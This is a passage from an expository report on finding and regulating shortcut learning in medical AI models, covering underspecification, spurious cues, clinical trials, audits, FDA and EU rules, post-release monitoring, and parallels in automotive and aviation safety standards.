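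In the third example, the team trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used three types of network, with five random starts for each. On the standard test, all 15 models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines the share of alerts that were correct with the share of cases caught.

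The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Staff order extra tests at unusual hours for patients who worry them, so both features partly reflect staff behavior. The scores fell and spread further apart. Two copies of the model differed only in their random start, yet one reacted far more strongly than the other. The decisions that changed were also mostly for different patients or moments in each copy.

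Kidney function also varies over the day, and the deleted tests held some real information about the patients, so the fall in scores does not only reflect reliance on staff behaviour. But a model trained without any time stamps did just as well on the standard test, so the original models' learned dependence on time stamps was unnecessary.

A clean debugging result applies only to the trained parameters that were tested, so developers who retrain the model, even with the same code and data, have to test it again. Passing one stress test also does not reliably predict passing another. In the experiments on photographs and text, results from different stress tests were often only weakly correlated.

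If underspecification produces some copies that avoid a shortcut and score as well as the rest, developers can select one of those. They can't avoid the shortcut without losing accuracy when it adds information that the rest of the input lacks. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of surgeons who draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. The ink may record a judgement that nobody could make from the photograph alone, so any model with the best possible score on such data has to use it. But the marks would be missing when a doctor needs the model's help to make that judgement.

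The medical experiments show that the copies differ, but not how many patients would receive worse care as a result. They probably understate how much the copies can vary, because developers make many arbitrary choices besides the random start.

### Who decides that a cue is spurious?

Intervention tests can show that a model uses a cue, but not whether it should. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is associated with the label in the training set but does not predict it. This definition fits a hospital tag, but it fits a patient's sex poorly because many diseases are more common in one sex.

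Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how researchers use the word and found that they do not rely on formal definitions alone. They also judge a correlation by its practical effects, such as whether it helps with the task, changes how the model behaves or conflicts with a broader goal such as fairness. In medicine, that judgement depends on what the model is for:

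| Cue | Valid use | Invalid use |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex | Estimating a person's risk of breast cancer | Deciding whether a radiograph shows fluid around the lungs |
| Chest drain | Searching an archive for patients who have had a pneumothorax | Finding an untreated pneumothorax in an emergency department |
| Antibiotic order | Counting the patients a ward is treating for infection | Warning doctors of sepsis before they suspect it |
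| Ventilator | Predicting deaths among patients under current care | Deciding who needs a ventilator |

The entry for sex and radiographs is open to dispute because, as with the COVID-19 radiographs, inferring sex from the image could give a model a small advantage even at other hospitals. The problem is how doctors use the output. Suppose 20% of men and 10% of women in a clinic have the disease, and a man's radiograph gives no evidence about the disease beyond revealing his sex. A model that has learned the difference in risk between the sexes gives him a risk of 20%. If his doctor takes this as a reading of the image alone and multiplies the odds by 2.25 because he is a man, the patient's sex is counted twice and the estimate rises to 36%.

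A developer could abuse this flexibility by declaring any cue valid after finding that the model relies on it. To prevent this, clinicians can write down which cues are acceptable for the intended use before anyone tests the model. If a hospital later wants to use an archive-search tool in its emergency department, it has to review the list again, because a test that rightly didn't check for reliance on the chest drain would no longer be adequate.

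### Does a model without shortcuts help patients?

Even a model that uses only valid signs of disease can fail to improve anyone's health. It might find tumours that would never have caused harm, or raise alerts after the doctor has already acted. Medicine has often been wrong about treatments that seemed well reasoned. For decades, surgeons removed the whole breast and the underlying muscle because they believed taking more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials found that less extensive operations gave similar survival.

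The most direct evidence of benefit comes from trials that randomly assign patients to care with or without the model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, according to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for them.

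The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are cancers that the screening missed. The interval cancer rate is a stricter measure than the number of cancers found, which could rise just because the AI flags harmless ones.

| | With AI | Without AI |
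|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if it increased the rate by no more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. The data are compatible with a change between a 35% fall and an 18% rise, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this outcome, but not that it was better. The evidence for improved sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), and the AI also reduced the radiologists'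 workload.

MASAI did not test what the AI relied on. If the AI used any shortcuts, the results already included the harm they caused, and the overall outcome was still acceptable. That is reassuring for Swedish women screened in the same way, but it does not rule out a shortcut that works in Sweden and fails elsewhere. This is a real possibility because other mammography models have relied on differences between scanners and datasets. Radiologists also read every mammogram and may have caught some of the AI's mistakes, so the trial does not show how safe the AI would be without them.

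A trial of this size can also miss harm in a small slice. Each group had about 53,000 women, so a slice containing 1% of them would have about 530 women and, at the average rates, roughly one interval cancer per group. The trial could not detect a doubling of the risk in that slice. In the larger slices the researchers examined, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. The gain did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

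### Explanation or validation?

The MASAI trial provided evidence for an AI system but no explanation of how the system works. Researchers disagree about whether such evidence is enough. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee concluded from their COVID-19 experiments that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because a model can pass external validation by using spurious cues that work at every hospital.

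The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that empirically demonstrated accuracy should take priority over explanation. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) summarises the argument and replies to it. Much about how diseases and drugs work is unknown. Doctors often can't explain why a treatment helps, and patients don't usually see that as a reason to refuse it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. On this view, requiring explanations could keep a more accurate model away from patients whose disease it would have found.

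Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues also put validation ahead of explanation in 2021. They were criticising explanations of single predictions in particular, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. A doctor who sees a heatmap often cannot tell whether it makes sense for that patient and falls back on intuition. In one experiment, people were less likely to catch obvious errors when the model showed them its formula than when it gave no explanation, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk Ghassemi gave in 2020. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises a 2021 article in which Babic and colleagues call what users gain from after-the-fact explanations "ersatz understanding".

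Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals do not have to choose between explanation and validation. A developer can use explanations to discard an implausible model before spending years on a trial. Trials also have weaknesses, since their patients may not be typical and their results can go out of date. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They think a complex AI system is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because its users need to understand how it can go wrong.

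Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a model's accuracy can change when a hospital gets a new scanner or its doctors change how they order tests, while aspirin has the same chemical structure in every hospital. A successful trial of a model therefore supports a narrower conclusion than a successful trial of a drug.

Explanations may also matter for fairness. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when a model helps decide who gets scarce treatment, fairness requires an explanation as well as accuracy. A patient refused an intensive-care bed could reasonably ask why, even if the model is right more often than the doctors. Rudin argues for models that people can read from the start, and such models would meet this demand most directly.

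The two sides disagree less about debugging than their slogans suggest. Ghassemi mainly objects to showing doctors explanations as a reason for trust, and the 2020 talk recommended using explanations to audit and monitor models. Cinà and colleagues concede that heatmaps are ambiguous, and expect explanations of single predictions to work better with patient records. DeGrave's team got its most convincing evidence by swapping markers, which does not require a doctor to trust a heatmap.

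People still disagree about whether a hospital may use a model that has proven benefits but makes its predictions for unknown reasons. The case for allowing it is strong where a trial has measured outcomes that matter to patients and the hospital uses the model under similar conditions. Few models have evidence of that kind. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical-informatics journals include even external validation. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) adds that studies of a model's usefulness after deployment are rare, and proposes that hospitals regularly validate models on their own patients.

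Suppose a Swedish clinic that took part in MASAI buys new mammography machines. The trial cannot show whether the AI will work as well on their images, and another trial could take years. The clinic could much sooner process its existing images to look as if they came from the new machines and check whether the AI's risk scores shift. If the scores stay the same, the clinic has some reassurance about that one change, but it would still need to follow its patients to learn whether the rate of interval cancers has changed.

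## Who does the debugging, and what must they show before and after release?

The Swedish clinic could run its test on processed images without the developer's help, but only the developer could retrain the model if the risk scores shifted. Developers have the training data and parameters, and hospitals have the patients, so neither can do all of the debugging alone. Regulators decide what a developer must show before selling the model.

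### How practitioners look for failures

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 computer-vision practitioners and took each through a scenario about handling a model's failures. The practitioners followed widely varying procedures, overlooked some kinds of failure, and generally did not use the tools that researchers had published for this work. The study was not about medicine, but it suggests that methods such as Domino and SpRAy may rarely reach the people who could use them.

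Even thinking of possible failures is difficult. For *fAIlureNotes* (2023), researchers interviewed ten people about how they understand model failures and encouraged them to "break" an object-detection system with realistic but difficult pictures. The problems they recorded included biases in what people chose to explore and trouble forming hypotheses about errors.

People who find a model's failure may still choose the wrong fix. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), 14 practitioners at Microsoft used an error-analysis tool and proposed fixes for the failures it found. Those who wanted to change the network's architecture most often suggested giving it more capacity. That could help a network that confuses two patterns, but a larger network can still rely on a spurious feature.

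Users can supply some of the missing hypotheses. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, built a program that groups users' descriptions of how a model failed, so that developers can look for patterns and check them. The model improved with more data from the groups that developers identified. In a hospital, several radiologists might each report a missed pneumothorax, and a developer could notice that none of the patients had a chest drain. The method works only for errors that users recognise.

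The best clinical figures come from *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), a survey which found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. A local accuracy test would probably miss a model's reliance on chest drains.

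### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding a model's weaknesses before they harm patients. The pneumothorax detector can serve as an example.

The auditors first write down what the model is for, who will use it and on which patients. If an emergency department will use the detector to find untreated cases, they already know that a test set full of patients with chest drains is unsuitable.

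Next, the auditors map the risks. They list each part of the system, from the scanner to the doctor who reads the output, and ask how it could fail and what would happen to the patient. This method comes from engineering and is called failure modes and effects analysis. In a common version, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. A missed pneumothorax in a patient without a drain might score 9 × 4 × 8 = 288, while a false alarm caused by a drain might score 3 × 5 × 2 = 30. The scores are judgements, so they are useful mainly for deciding what to test first. The auditors also collect documents, including descriptions of the training data and results of earlier tests.

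Testing has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, clinicians look through the model's mistakes for patterns. In subgroup testing, the auditors measure performance on groups chosen in advance, such as patients without a drain. In adversarial testing, they try to make the model fail, for example by adding a drain to a healthy patient's image.

Finally, the auditors report what they found and how to reduce the risks. They might recommend retraining the detector, warning its users, or keeping it out of the emergency department. They also plan when to repeat the audit.

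Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a hip-fracture detector with a near-perfect AUROC. The detector made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. The balance between missed fractures and false alarms at the chosen threshold also changed substantially on data from another hospital. AUROC can't show this change because it depends only on how the scores rank patients. If every score at a new hospital were 0.2 lower, the AUROC would stay the same, but fewer fractures would reach the alert threshold.

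The audit gives a team several chances to find a shortcut. However, the map and the subgroups depend on what the team thinks of in advance, so only the error analysis can reveal a shortcut the team didn't expect.

### Who has access to what

Liu and colleagues propose that developers and users share responsibility for audits and safety monitoring. The usual division of access supports this:

| | Developer | Hospital | Regulator |
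|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Rarely | The developer's description |
| Parameters and embeddings | Yes, unless another company supplies the model | Rarely | Not normally |
| Inputs and outputs in use | If hospitals share them | Yes | Not normally |
| Patients' later outcomes | If hospitals share them | Yes, often after a delay | Reports of some serious incidents |

A developer can audit the training data or edit the network's embeddings. A hospital can compare predictions with its patients' outcomes, and can swap tags or markers in images if it is able to submit edited ones. Regulators see problems from many hospitals but mostly rely on the developer's own tests.

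Generative products often involve a fourth party, the company that supplies the foundation model. The device's developer may then have no more access to that model's training data than the hospital does.

### What US regulators ask for

None of the four FDA policies described here requires developers to search for shortcuts, though some of the tests in them could reveal one.

The most relevant guidance is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers devices that contain AI. It was issued in January 2025 and is still a draft, labeled "Not for implementation" and non-binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that FDA aims to finish it during the 2027 fiscal year.

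In the draft, the FDA recommends external validation. According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, developers should also plan subgroup analyses by clinical site, equipment, patient characteristics and other relevant confounding factors. An analysis by site would expose the pneumonia model's dependence on tags. An analysis by equipment might have revealed the dependence on scanners in the mammography studies. A developer would find the dependence on chest drains only by recognising them as a confounding factor.

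A *predetermined change control plan* lets a developer update a device without submitting a new application each time. The developer describes the planned changes, their possible effects and how it will test them, and FDA reviews the plan in advance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

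A plan might allow yearly retraining as long as the AUROC stays above 0.90. D'Amour and colleagues showed that copies of a model with nearly equal scores can behave differently under stress tests. A retrained detector could therefore pass the AUROC check and still depend on a new cue. To guard against this, the developer could add the marker swap or another intervention test to the plan.

The January 2026 guidance on *clinical decision support* determines which software is exempt from device regulation. Exempt software must meet four criteria (Mondaq, 2026): it must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, it must support a health professional's decision, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. A radiograph detector is therefore still regulated as a device, but some models built on patient records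 are not.

The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements when otherwise exempt software recommends a single option, if that option is the only clinically appropriate one. Developers may also have more freedom in how they explain the software, because describing its general approach can be enough. A sepsis alarm may still count as a device, because the FDA considers whether a doctor has time to review the recommendation.

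The fourth criterion gives doctors a chance to notice an implausible reason, but it is a poor substitute for debugging. A summary saying that a pneumonia model combines a patient's history, age and test results would not reveal that the model treats asthma as protective. If software is exempt, the hospital may be the only party outside the company that checks it.

### Generative devices and the comments on them

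In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for early input and says it is not draft guidance. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names a possible exception, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

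The FDA proposes to judge a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Testing would resemble how the medical profession assesses doctors. Developers would first test the finished product on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions.

Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, lists ten areas for the benchmarks. None is a search for shortcuts, but two are fairly close. One covers repeated runs, reworded questions and changes in the order of inputs, much like the tests Gu and colleagues ran on GPT-5. The other compares subgroups of patients. A third area counts false confidence as a safety failure, so a developer could also use it to test whether a model describes missing images.

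Foundation models make such testing harder because their suppliers can change them. In 2024, Innolitics proposed to FDA that developers repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. FDA now raises the problem itself and, according to Covington, is considering voluntary files in which suppliers would give the agency information about their models. The developer would still have to evaluate the finished device.

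The most disputed question may be whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, supports this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is true, but failures that a developer could have found before release can harm patients, and even diligent monitoring can miss shortcuts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA's device centre has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

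FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) for tests of specific tasks rather than of general competence. It also asked for examples of when running a product alongside normal care, with its output hidden, would provide enough evidence. Task-specific tests suit debugging better, since whether a cue is spurious depends on the task.

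Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups argued developers should be accountable for a device's safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate it. This argument is strong when the fault is in the training data, which a hospital cannot inspect. It is weaker when the fault appears because a hospital replaced its scanners, since the developer may not know about the change.

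### What European law asks for

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks this evidence before the product goes on sale. The manufacturer must then collect data on the device in use and report serious incidents. The regulation requires software to perform reliably but does not explicitly require manufacturers to check whether it relies on shortcuts.

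The AI Act comes closer. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is, or is part of, a medical device that a notified body must assess. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. They must also test the system and make it suitably accurate and robust. A dataset audit such as G-AUDIT would be a sensible way to examine the data for bias, but the Act doesn't specify such a method, so a developer could check the balance of ages and sexes and never consider hospital tags.

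These duties do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, and to a separate list of high-risk uses, in areas such as employment, from 2 December 2027. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market until their developers change the design significantly, so an older detector could stay in use without meeting the new requirements.

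### The evidence behind devices on the market

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) counted more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices with US authorisation in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024. Public evidence about them is limited. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, developers reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site.

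A later review by Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) similarly found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices (43%). Xtalks' *What the FDA's Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices Means* cites another review, in which only 3.6% of device approvals reported patients' race or ethnicity.

These figures mean that a hospital often cannot tell from public sources whether a device works at more than one site, let alone whether its developer looked for shortcuts. The figures cannot establish how many devices lack evidence altogether, because companies may have given FDA more than these public documents contain.

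### Silent trials and local validation

A hospital can test a model further in a *silent trial*, which runs the model on patients' data as it arrives without showing the output to clinicians. The model cannot influence treatment, so staff can compare its predictions with what happens under normal care. The trial also tests every step from the scanner to the prediction, including steps that a test on archived data may skip.

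In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, at the start of the silent trial. The team found that the infants' ages, the share of left and right kidneys and the image format had all changed. After they dealt with these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

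No infant received worse care because of the fault. Because the three changes occurred together, the team could not identify from the result alone which cue the model relied on, but the result narrowed their search. Like external validation, a silent trial will not expose a cue that works equally well in the new data.

It also cannot show how doctors will respond to the model's output. And since it describes the hospital at a single point in time, staff need to keep checking the model after they switch it on.

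### Why monitoring can miss a fault

The quickest form of monitoring compares today's inputs or scores with those at release. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of patients whose scores fell in band i at release, and bᵢ is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 indicate little change. Suppose a model flagged 10% of patients at release and now flags 20%. With two bands (flagged and not flagged), the index is 0.1 × ln 2 + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. The number of alerts has doubled, but the index is still below 0.1. Narrower bands might reveal more, and counting alerts would reveal this change immediately.

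Large shifts are easier to notice. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model had begun to raise spurious alerts. But the hospital needs correct labels to measure the model's errors, because a change in scores may only mean that more patients are sick.

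Labels often arrive late, and they arrive sooner for patients the model has flagged. Suppose 100 patients have lung cancer and a model flags 60 of them. Doctors investigate those patients immediately and confirm all 60 cancers. In the first six months, doctors find only ten of the 40 cancers the model missed. At that point the model seems to have caught 60 of 70 cancers, a sensitivity of 86%, but its true sensitivity is 60%. If the model missed those 40 patients because they lacked a spurious cue, most of the patients who could reveal the shortcut are absent from the data.

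Treatment can also make it impossible to tell a sound model from a faulty one by patient outcomes alone. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and treatment saves 30 of the 40. The records show ten deteriorations among 100 flagged patients. A faulty model that flagged patients by their ward would leave the same record if ten of them deteriorated despite treatment and the other 90 had never been at risk. If the developers retrain on the records, the new model may wrongly learn that the first model's patients were at low risk, as the pneumonia models did with asthma patients.

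An alert can lead to the evidence that is later used to confirm it. For example, a false sepsis alert can prompt clinicians to place orders that then count as evidence of sepsis.

A hospital can limit these problems by recording when each alert appeared and what staff did next. It can also have experts review a random sample of patients whom the model did not flag, which would correct the sensitivity estimate in the cancer example. The effect of treatment is harder to remove. The hospital could withhold alerts for a random share of patients, but this is ethical only while nobody knows whether the alerts help.

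### What recalls reveal

When a company or regulator finds a serious fault, the company may recall the device. For software, this often means correcting it with an update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices, about 6%, to 182 recalls. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. Earlier testing may have caught some of the faults, but the devices also differed in other ways.

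These figures do not show how many recalls were due to shortcuts. A recall notice may describe a wrong measurement without tracing it to a feature of the training data, and some AI devices contain hardware and ordinary software that can fail. A model that has never been recalled may still rely on shortcuts. A radiologist who catches a pneumothorax that the model missed may never report the error, and a single report would look like an isolated mistake. To recognise the pattern, someone would have to collect such cases from several hospitals and record which patients had a chest drain.

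## How do the car and aviation industries look for the same faults?

After a failure, a company that runs driverless taxis can search its whole fleet for similar ones because it owns the vehicles and their logs, whereas the maker of a pneumothorax detector may never learn of a case the detector missed. The car and aviation industries also have safeguards that most medical models lack. Developers write down the conditions in which a system may operate (its *operational design domain*), test the system in simulation, and add monitors that hand control to a person or stop the vehicle when something goes wrong.

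Shortcuts can still go undetected. If a car's pedestrian detector learned from photographs in which most pedestrians were on marked crossings, it might rely on the painted stripes and miss someone crossing elsewhere.

### Hazards without a malfunction

The car safety standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, as in the pedestrian example. These hazards come from a *functional insufficiency*, which means that the specification is incomplete or the system does not perform well enough. The insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour under a *triggering condition*, such as a pedestrian away from a crossing.

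ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car brakes for a pedestrian on a crossing | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, and the developers know it |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car copes with a road layout nobody tested | Area 3: the car misses pedestrians away from crossings, and nobody has noticed |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from unknown to known, and mitigating it moves it from unsafe to safe. Once testers notice the missed pedestrians, the developers could retrain the detector, restrict the system to motorways or have the car hand control back to the driver. An undiscovered shortcut belongs in area 3, the area that slice discovery searches.

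Developers cannot list all the scenarios in area 3, so they have to estimate the remaining risk statistically. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes one of the standard's methods, in which developers vary the details of a scenario systematically or at random. They can also use test drives, but these take a long time. If the acceptable rate were one dangerous event per 10 million kilometres, the 3/n rule would require about 30 million kilometres without an event, all with the same software and in representative traffic.

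The standard also requires developers to consider whether a triggering condition is more common in some scenarios than in others. Suppose 10% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night and 5% of all encounters happen away from a crossing. Multiplying the two gives 0.5% for encounters at night and away from a crossing. But if 30% of night-time encounters happen away from a crossing, the true figure is 3%, six times as high.

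Reichenbächer and colleagues, who work at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, want to measure such frequencies with customers' cars. Their method reduces each drive to a sequence of manoeuvres and fits a curve to each vehicle's movement, so the car has much less data to transmit. They had not yet decided how to represent correlations between the details of a scenario.

The four areas help organise the search, but they do not show when it is complete. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard assumes developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before deployment.

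### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both standards to AI. Its most relevant addition for debugging is a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. In the pedestrian example, developers could identify the link between people and crossings during the safety analysis. They could then require a minimum share of pedestrians away from crossings, check the images against that requirement, and add new cases as the fleet encounters them.

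The document also covers the period after release, including field data collection, retraining, revalidation and renewed approval. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that insufficiencies found during operation are among the recommended sources of new safety requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets few detailed requirements because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It gives principles for arguing that a particular system is safe, so a developer who never thinks of crossings could follow it and still miss the shortcut. The document also depends on someone having already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this has not been done for Level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself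 but a person must take over on request.

### Rendering the same object in different scenes

In a simulator, developers can change one detail of a scene and keep the rest the same. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program that does this for models that recognise everyday objects. The user supplies three-dimensional models of the objects and a set of backgrounds, then chooses what to vary, such as pose, distance or light. A search policy determines which combinations to render. The correct label for each picture is always known because the program placed the object in it. The program runs the model under test on each picture and shows the user where the model failed.

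The researchers tested a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. Mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, so the team suspected that the network relied on the drink. They rendered the mug from a fixed viewpoint with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee.

The prediction stayed the same across all the liquids for only 20.7% of viewpoints. The network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher got from the hypothesis to this result in less than a day.

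Like the marker swap on COVID-19 radiographs, this is direct evidence that a model uses a cue. But the network recognised this mug in only 13.4% of simple views on a white background, so its answers may have been unstable for other reasons too. The shift towards "coffee mug" when coffee was present is therefore better evidence than the 20.7% figure.

Simulation can also expose failures that occur only when two conditions are combined. The network usually recognised an orange at double size, but failed to when the orange was set against one sunny mountain background. An audit that examines attributes one at a time would miss this failure.

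To test whether the failures also occurred outside simulation, the researchers recreated scenes in a room and photographed them. They chose ten scenes per object, five that the network had classified correctly in simulation and five that it had not. The photograph and the simulation gave the same result in 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement tended to be lower for metal objects such as hammers, whose reflections are harder to simulate.

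### A robotaxi recall from first report to fix

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. According to Michigan Public (2025), NHTSA was responding to a media report about a Waymo car that had not remained stopped for a school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause.

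Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

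Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after the repair was complete, it decided to conduct a formal recall.

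Waymo reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations related to the fault. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports 20 incidents that school year from the Austin school district alone. The two figures measure different things, since a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. According to the recall report, Waymo validated the fix successfully, but the report does not give the rate of illegal passes before and after the update.

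The record describes a new prediction method that interacted badly with an existing rule. It mentions no spurious cue or fault in the training data, so it does not support calling this fault a shortcut. The case is still relevant to debugging because a change to one component made another behave dangerously, and testing the prediction method separately might not have revealed this.

Later recalls cover other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars driving at speed through motorway construction zones.

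### What EASA asks of aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that a system's possible effect on safety also determines how much assurance it needs.

| Level | Role of the AI | Proposed specifications (NPA 2025-07) | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
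| 1 | Assists a person | Covered | Covered |
| 2 | Cooperates or collaborates with a person | Covered | Covered |
| 3 | Advanced automation, with the user remote or absent | Not covered | Covered |

Neither text is binding yet. EASA drafted the specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, the newest text, is technical guidance. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules) and Level 3. The consultation on it closed on 12 August 2026.

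EASA set out the main ideas in the previous issue: *learning assurance*, explainability and the operational design domain. Conventional aviation software has to meet written requirements that engineers can trace through the code. Engineers can't trace requirements through a trained network in this way, so learning assurance requires evidence about how the developers chose the data, trained the model and checked that it works on new cases.

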